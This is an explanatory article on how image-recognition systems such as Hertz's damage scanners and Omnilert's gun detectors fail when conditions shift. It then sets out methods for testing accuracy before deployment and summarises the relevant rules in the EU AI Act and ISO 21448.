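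In 2026, Jack Schlossberg, then a candidate for Congress, called on the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, but the agency would not confirm any investigation, according to theautoworld360's *Hertz Says Its AI Catches Damage, JFK’s Grandson Says It’s Catching Renters* (2026). The rental industry held its first open discussion of the complaints at a trade show in May. Romjue (2026), a trade editor, titled an account of the event *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*, arguing that people should make the final decision.

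The amount of coverage is a poor guide to the number of errors. The examples in Senator Blumenthal's letter came from two news articles, and the OECD's incident database lists the complaints with an AI-generated summary (OECD's *Hertz's AI Damage Scanner Triggers Controversy Over Excessive Customer Charges* (2025)). One disputed dent can therefore appear in a newspaper, the letter and the database, and a reader might count it three times.

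### Gun detection in two schools

Some US schools use software that searches security camera video for guns. In two incidents in 2025, software from the same supplier, Omnilert, missed a gun in one case and reported a gun where there was none in the other.

On October 20, 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding an empty Doritos packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him, searched him and found no weapon. The student said he had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out, and that police told him it looked like a gun.

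The school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. The police response therefore depended on both the software's recognition error and a failure of communication between staff. Omnilert acknowledged that the object was not a gun but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to alert people who then check the image.

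Frequent false alarms are likely in any such system because guns are so rare. Suppose a district's software checks one frame per second from each of 1,000 cameras for eight hours a day, or 28.8 million frames in total. If it wrongly detects a gun in one frame in ten million, it raises about three false alarms a day, while years may pass without a real gun. Nearly every alert would be false, so the district needs a reliable way to cancel alerts.

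The opposite error occurred at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on January 22, 2025, when Omnilert's software did not detect a 17-year-old student's gun. He shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school district said that he and the gun were not close enough to a camera for an accurate reading. Omnilert attributed the failure to the position of the cameras and the visibility of the gun. According to the district, the software later reacted to the guns of police officers who came to the school.

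The farther an object is from a camera, the fewer pixels it takes up. A camera with a 90-degree field of view and images 1,920 pixels wide captures a width of 20 metres at a distance of 10 metres, so a pistol 20 centimetres long is about 19 pixels long. At 40 metres it is about 5 pixels long, and a hand may cover half of it. If the gun at Antioch was that small in the image or hidden from view, better training might not have helped, but more cameras or different camera positions could have. The software detected officers' guns, which shows that it was running, but not that it would have recognised the student's gun at the same distance.

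Neither explanation is as strong as evidence from a controlled test. Someone could test whether light or angle contributed to the false alarm in Baltimore County by photographing the same kind of packet from the same camera at different times of day and running the software on the images. A similar test at Antioch with a replica gun could measure how close a gun must be to the camera for the software to detect it.

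### Comparing the cases

| Case | Strongest evidence | Open question about the cause | Missing count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | Preliminary findings by a regulator with access to company data | Were the missed vehicles visible in the images? | Distance driven on FSD in poor visibility |
| Hertz scanners | Renters' accounts, at least one of which Hertz disputes | Were the marks dents or shadows? | Share of charges that an independent inspector would reject |
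| Baltimore County | The company and the school district agree that there was no gun | Did light, angle or the shape of the packet cause the error? | False alarms per hour of video |
| Antioch | The company and the school district agree that the software missed the gun | Did any camera capture the gun clearly enough? | Share of visible guns that the software detects |

The false alarm in Baltimore County is the clearest recognition error, because nobody disputes what the object was. The Tesla file is the most detailed and the only one in which a regulator has compared several similar failures. The claim that Hertz's scanners mistake shadows for dents has the weakest support.

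People were supposed to catch the software's mistakes in all of these systems, but the time they had varied widely. A Tesla driver may have a second or two and school staff perhaps a minute, while Hertz could wait a day before sending a bill. Adding a human check is therefore a more realistic remedy for mistaken rental charges than for a car's errors in fog. Such a check also helps only with false alarms. At Antioch, the software raised no alert about the student's gun, so staff had nothing to review.

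None of these cases is firm evidence that a distribution shift caused the failure, because that depends on what the training images contained. NHTSA has requested the number of fog, glare and dust images, which could help show whether a shift caused the failure in Tesla's warning software.

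## How to test for loss of accuracy before deployment

Developers can find many of these failures before a system goes into use. The first step is to list the conditions in which it will be used. For a city that wants to find potholes with phones mounted in its buses, the list might include two phone models, day and dusk, dry and wet roads, and five districts. These make 40 combinations, and testing each with 100 labelled images would take 4,000 images. Few developers can test everything, so they should start with the combinations that are common and those in which an error would do the most harm. Setting the lowest acceptable score for each condition in advance also helps, because developers may be tempted to lower it after seeing the results.

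*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes conditions that are absent from the training images from those that are present but rare. If the training set has no images from a district, the developer should test on that whole district. If dusk images make up 2% of the training set, the developer can test on other dusk images but should score them separately. Many real tasks need both kinds of test. For example, one WILDS test uses satellite images from later years than the training images and scores each region of the world separately.

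### Splitting images by place, event, camera or date

If a system will be used in new places, its test images have to come from places that are not in the training images. The same applies to new disasters, cameras and years. Cioppa and colleagues consider geographically separate training and test images a minimum requirement for future tests of damage mapping.

Randomly splitting images into training and test sets can hide a loss of accuracy on new objects. If a bus records ten frames of each pothole and a program randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training, nearly every test frame has a close copy among the training images. A model can then score well by memorizing those potholes.

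Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured how much such leakage can matter. They predicted the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite measurements, climate and terrain. Their reference data came from about 11.8 million trees, grouped into roughly 60,000 squares, each one kilometre wide. They tested the same kind of model with a random split of the data and with a split into 44 geographical clusters.

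| Test | R² (share of variation predicted) | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Split by geographical cluster | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82.0 |

The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation with the random split, but with the geographical split it was barely better than always predicting the average. Removing all training squares within a set distance of each test square also lowered R², from 0.50 without a gap to about 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres.

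A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model. The satellite, climate and terrain values were distinctive enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres, so the full model could base its predictions on the tree mass of nearby forest. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and not a neural network applied to photographs.

Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, found a smaller but still substantial inflation of accuracy with a convolutional network. They flew drones over 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 by 100 metres, and cut each image into tiles about 2.6 metres wide. They trained the network to outline ten tree species, then tested each trained version on held-out tiles from its training sites and on tiles from seven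 other sites. Testing on tiles from the training sites overstated the F1 score by 14.6% with 40 training sites, 17.7% with 25 and 27.9% with 10.

Neighbouring tiles can show the same treetop, which explains part of the leakage. But even distant tiles from one flight were more alike than tiles from different flights, perhaps because they were taken in the same light and season. Leaving a gap of a few metres between training and test tiles is therefore not enough, and a developer should put all the tiles from a flight in either the training set or the test set. Altering the training tiles' brightness, contrast or orientation did not reduce the overstatement.

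A random split is still right for some purposes. If an agency has labelled randomly chosen buildings throughout a town, a random sample of those buildings gives a fair estimate of how accurate its map of that town is. Kattenborn and colleagues stress that how well the model will do in another town is a different question. Their earlier review found that more than 90% of studies using convolutional networks on such images did not separate training and test images by place.

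The validation images should also come from different places than the training images. For the wildlife cameras in WILDS, Koh and colleagues trained on one group of cameras, chose settings on a second and ran the final test on a third. If they had chosen settings using images from the training cameras, they might have picked those that best helped the model memorise the backgrounds.

### Telling a shift from a harder test

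A lower score in a new place can come from the shift or from harder images, and it can be unclear which, as with the European streets in the AI City Challenge. In one of the WILDS tests, a detector counts heads of wheat in fields photographed from above. Crowded heads are harder to tell apart, so in countries where wheat grows densely, even a detector trained on images from those countries would do worse.

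Koh and colleagues recommend comparing two models on the same test images. One model is trained without images from the new conditions, and the other is trained on a mixture that includes some of them.

| Test images | Trained without the new conditions | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, new countries | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Land use seen from satellites, later years, worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |
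| Treated cells under a microscope, new laboratory batches | 29.9% | 39.8% |

Comparison with models trained on a mixture shows that 10 to 16 points of the loss were avoidable. This comparison needs labelled images from the new conditions, which a developer may not have. Without them, the best available figure is the drop in accuracy from familiar to new places, but it also includes any difference in difficulty between those places.

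WILDS includes only datasets with a large drop in accuracy, so it can't be used to estimate how often accuracy falls. For example, Koh and colleagues left out a test of object recognition on BDD100K driving images from different locations because the change of location caused no appreciable loss.

### Scoring each condition separately

An average can look good even if a model is nearly useless in one condition. Suppose 95% of the test images are clear daytime ones, on which a model is 92% accurate, and 5% are night images, on which it is 40% accurate. Its overall accuracy is

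0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40% = 89.4%

A second model with 94% accuracy by day and 10% at night would average 89.8%. A buyer who saw only the averages would choose the second model, although it fails on nine out of ten night images. With separate scores, a buyer can also recalculate the average for a different mix of day and night images. If half the images were taken at night, the first model would average 66% and the second 52%.

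Rare conditions usually have few test images, so their scores are uncertain. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the approximate 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way for 100 test images and 2.5 points for 1,000. If 5% of images are taken at night, a random test set of 1,000 will contain about 50 night images, and a score of 40% on them has a margin of error of about 14 points. To reduce that margin to 5 points, the developer needs about 370 night images. Collecting them at random would mean labelling about 7,400 images, so it is much cheaper to take photographs at night.

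The formula understates the margin of error when the images resemble each other. If 1,000 images come from 20 streets, 50 from each, and the model's errors within a street have a correlation of 0.2, the images carry only as much information as about 93 independent ones. The margin is then 8 percentage points instead of 2.5. Adding streets would reduce it more than adding photographs of the same streets.

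Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the condition where it does worst. In an example from WILDS, a model that classifies land use from satellite images had a worst-group accuracy of 32.8%, in Africa, compared with 55.3% in the Americas. The training set contained far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

When a developer tests a model in many conditions, the lowest score tends to be too low by chance. If the model is 80% accurate in each of ten conditions and the developer tests 100 images of each, the lowest score will typically be around 74%. The developer can check the lowest score by testing the model on new images of that condition.

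Worst-group accuracy is harder to improve than to measure. Koh and colleagues tried a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. On later satellite images, its accuracy in the worst region was 30.8%, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training. Two other methods also did no better than ordinary training.

Accuracy can also be scored separately for conditions other than weather or place. In damage mapping, a separate score for buildings whose damage differs from their neighbours' can reveal that a model is judging buildings by the damage around them, a shortcut that barely affects the overall score.

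### Comparing the same image before and after a change

If a developer has two versions of each scene, made by photographing it twice or altering the first photo, comparing the model's answers pair by pair measures the loss of accuracy more precisely. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 clear images and 77% of 1,000 foggy ones. If the two sets show different scenes, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it may be chance. If they show the same scenes, and 40 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the margin is 1.4 points and the loss is clear.

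*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of answers, one to the original image and one to the altered image, into five groups: right both times, right then wrong (lost), wrong then right (gained), wrong with the same answer, and wrong with a different answer. The change in accuracy is the share gained minus the share lost. A model that loses 3% of answers and gains none therefore has the same 3-point drop as a far less stable model that loses 20% and gains 17%.

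Accuracy also does not measure confidence, which matters if a system refers every answer below a confidence threshold to a person. If the confidence of a right answer falls below the threshold, a person has to check it, even though accuracy has not changed. More dangerously, a right answer that the system accepted can become a wrong one that it still accepts.

Separate totals don't show whether the system has lost a right answer or replaced it with an error. In an example by Wei and colleagues, the system accepts predictions with at least 80% confidence, and a model classifies two images correctly, with 90% and 60% confidence. After a change, it classifies one correctly with 60% confidence and the other wrongly with 80%. If the image that started at 90% is still classified correctly, the system has lost a right answer it used to accept. If that image is now classified wrongly, the system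 has replaced an accepted right answer with an accepted error. The totals are the same in both cases, so a developer should store the name of the image with every prediction.

Paired results can also help decide which objects to photograph under real conditions. Wei and colleagues applied 18 digital corruptions to the original pictures behind ImageNet-ES and its printed version. They ranked the pictures by the average probability that a model still gave to the right class, and checked whether the lowest-ranked ones failed in the real photographs. The table gives the share of failures among the lowest-ranked 20% of pictures, averaged over 44 classifiers. It covers the milder camera settings, at which the models averaged at least 40% accuracy.

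| Ranking by | Screen photographs | Print photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Confidence on the original picture | 58% | 36% |

Picking pictures at random would find 20%. The ranking was hardly better than chance for prints photographed at the most extreme settings, where nearly everything fails. Pictures chosen by the ranking are harder than average, so they are useful for finding failures but would give too low an estimate of accuracy.

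### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before deploying a model in a new place, developers often have many images from there but no labels for them. The confidence-threshold method by Garg and colleagues, described earlier, predicts accuracy from the share of the model's answers above a certain confidence. Other methods predict it from how much several models agree.

The rate at which two models disagree sets a lower limit on their average error rate. When their answers differ, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of images, their average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement does not guarantee a low error rate, because two damage models that both judge a building by its neighbours can agree on nearly every building and make the same mistakes. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement work only if accuracy and agreement fall together in a regular way, and a developer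 cannot confirm this for a new place without some labels.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 measures that need only one model's predicted probabilities. Dispersity is how widely the model spreads its predictions across the classes. When images differ from the training data, a model may start to give almost all of them the same label with high confidence, and a measure based on confidence alone would give it a good score.

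The measure that did best on average is the nuclear norm, which combines confidence and dispersity. It starts from a table P with one row per image and one column per class, containing the model's probabilities. For n images and k classes, the score is

‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

where ‖P‖* is the sum of the table's singular values, numbers that describe how much independent variation it contains. With four classes and many images, the score is 1 if the model is fully confident and uses all classes equally often. It is 0.5 if the model confidently gives every image the same label, and 0.25 if it always gives each class 25%.

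A developer can turn the score into an accuracy estimate by corrupting labelled test images in various ways, plotting accuracy against the score and fitting a line. Deng and colleagues found that real test sets such as ImageNetV2 lay close to a line fitted on ImageNet-C. On average across their experiments, the score explained 98% of the variation in a model's accuracy between test sets, while the confidence threshold explained 89%.

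The measures gave less consistent results when used to rank different models on the same unlabelled images. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means that it had no relation to the actual order.

| Test images | Confidence threshold | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 0.11 | 0.77 |

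For the new hospital, choosing a model by the confidence threshold would have been little better than picking one at random.

One weakness of the nuclear norm is that it gives higher scores to models that predict all classes equally often. A perfect, fully confident damage model would score 1 in a town where half the buildings are damaged, but 0.82 where 3% are. Deng and colleagues found that the measure became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Damage mapping data usually has this degree of imbalance. Average confidence was less affected in the same test.

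None of these measures applies directly to object detectors, which produce no probabilities for a pedestrian they miss.

### Monitoring and withholding answers

Developers can keep calculating these estimates after deployment. A sudden fall in average confidence, for example, is a reason to look at the images, though it doesn't reveal the cause. Average confidence can also stay stable while accuracy falls, so someone needs to label a small random sample regularly. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen answers from the same conditions and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%.

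A system can abstain on individual images by sending low-confidence answers to a person. Suppose its confidence threshold is set so that it accepts 80% of its answers on clear images. In fog it might accept only 50%, which protects the user but raises the number of images the person must check from 20 in a hundred to 50. A developer should therefore report both the share of answers the system accepts and the accuracy of those answers for every condition. The share is easy to monitor because it needs no labels.

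Developers should test the detector's threshold in bad conditions too, because some out-of-distribution detectors tested on ImageNet-ES accepted many photographs that the model nearly always got wrong.

### Private test images

A buyer may not want to rely on tests that the developer ran. Cioppa and colleagues recommend "golden samples", the industry term for test images that an independent party holds and never releases. The developer doesn't see the images or the labels, so it can't tune the model to them.

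Even a secret test set leaks information if its owner reports scores too often. If a developer changes one answer and resubmits, a higher score shows that the new answer is right. Less deliberate leakage is probably more common. If 100 models are all 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically score about 83% on a test set of 1,000 images by luck alone. A developer who submits many versions and picks the one with the highest score will overestimate its accuracy in the same way. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk.

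Limiting the number of submissions slows the leak of information about the test images, and replacing the images from time to time makes what has leaked useless. Alternatively, developers can submit their finished systems to an independent party, which runs them all on unseen images and then publishes the images so that others can check the scores. Images that stay secret protect later tests better, but outsiders cannot check the quality of their labels. The buyer also has to pay for labelling images that it cannot share.

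Cioppa and colleagues also object to judging a model by a single score. When everyone optimises the same score, methods become similar, and in a recent challenge on mapping earthquake damage the leading results were so close that the organisers recognised the top four. They suggest using several scores and comparing each model with a simple baseline. In a contest on detecting illegal waste dumps, all the submitted methods did acceptably on the test set, but on the separate challenge images none had a higher F1 than a method with no skill. A baseline makes such a failure obvious. If half of the images show a dump, for example, a program that always answers "dump" has an F1 of 67%, so a model with an F1 of 65% does worse than that program.

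The conclusion that nobody can yet reliably predict a method's performance, or even its rank, on new data fits the BRIGHT Challenge but is too pessimistic for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. A buyer usually can't know in advance which kind of shift to expect. Good results on several held-out disasters are better evidence than a good result on one, but they don't guarantee a good result on the next.

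### What the EU AI Act and ISO 21448 require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings. The article sets no minimum score, but the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured.

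The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require a separate score for each condition, but Article 13 requires the instructions to name known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A provider who knows that a model's accuracy falls from 92% by day to 40% at night could therefore hardly state only the overall average of 89.4%.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems in listed fields such as biometrics and employment, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

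Many of the systems in the earlier sections may fall outside Article 15. The list of high-risk uses includes setting priorities for dispatching emergency services, so a damage map used to direct rescuers might count. Using a scanner to bill renters for dents is not on the list. The Act largely leaves cars to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

For driving functions, carmakers use ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian against low sun. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor.

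ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The carmaker looks for conditions that could trigger hazardous behavior, such as glare or an unusual pedestrian, and tests how the system handles them. If the risk is too high, the carmaker can improve the system or restrict where it can be used. It also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance by driving in varied conditions, and keep watching for them after the cars go on sale.

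The standard is not itself a law and sets no general pass mark for image recognition, so carmakers have to choose and justify their own limits. The US rule on automatic braking, by contrast, prescribes specific tests, including some in the dark. Showing that unknown hazards are rare takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million kilometres, a carmaker would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without one. If the failure occurs only in fog, the carmaker would have to drive that distance in fog.
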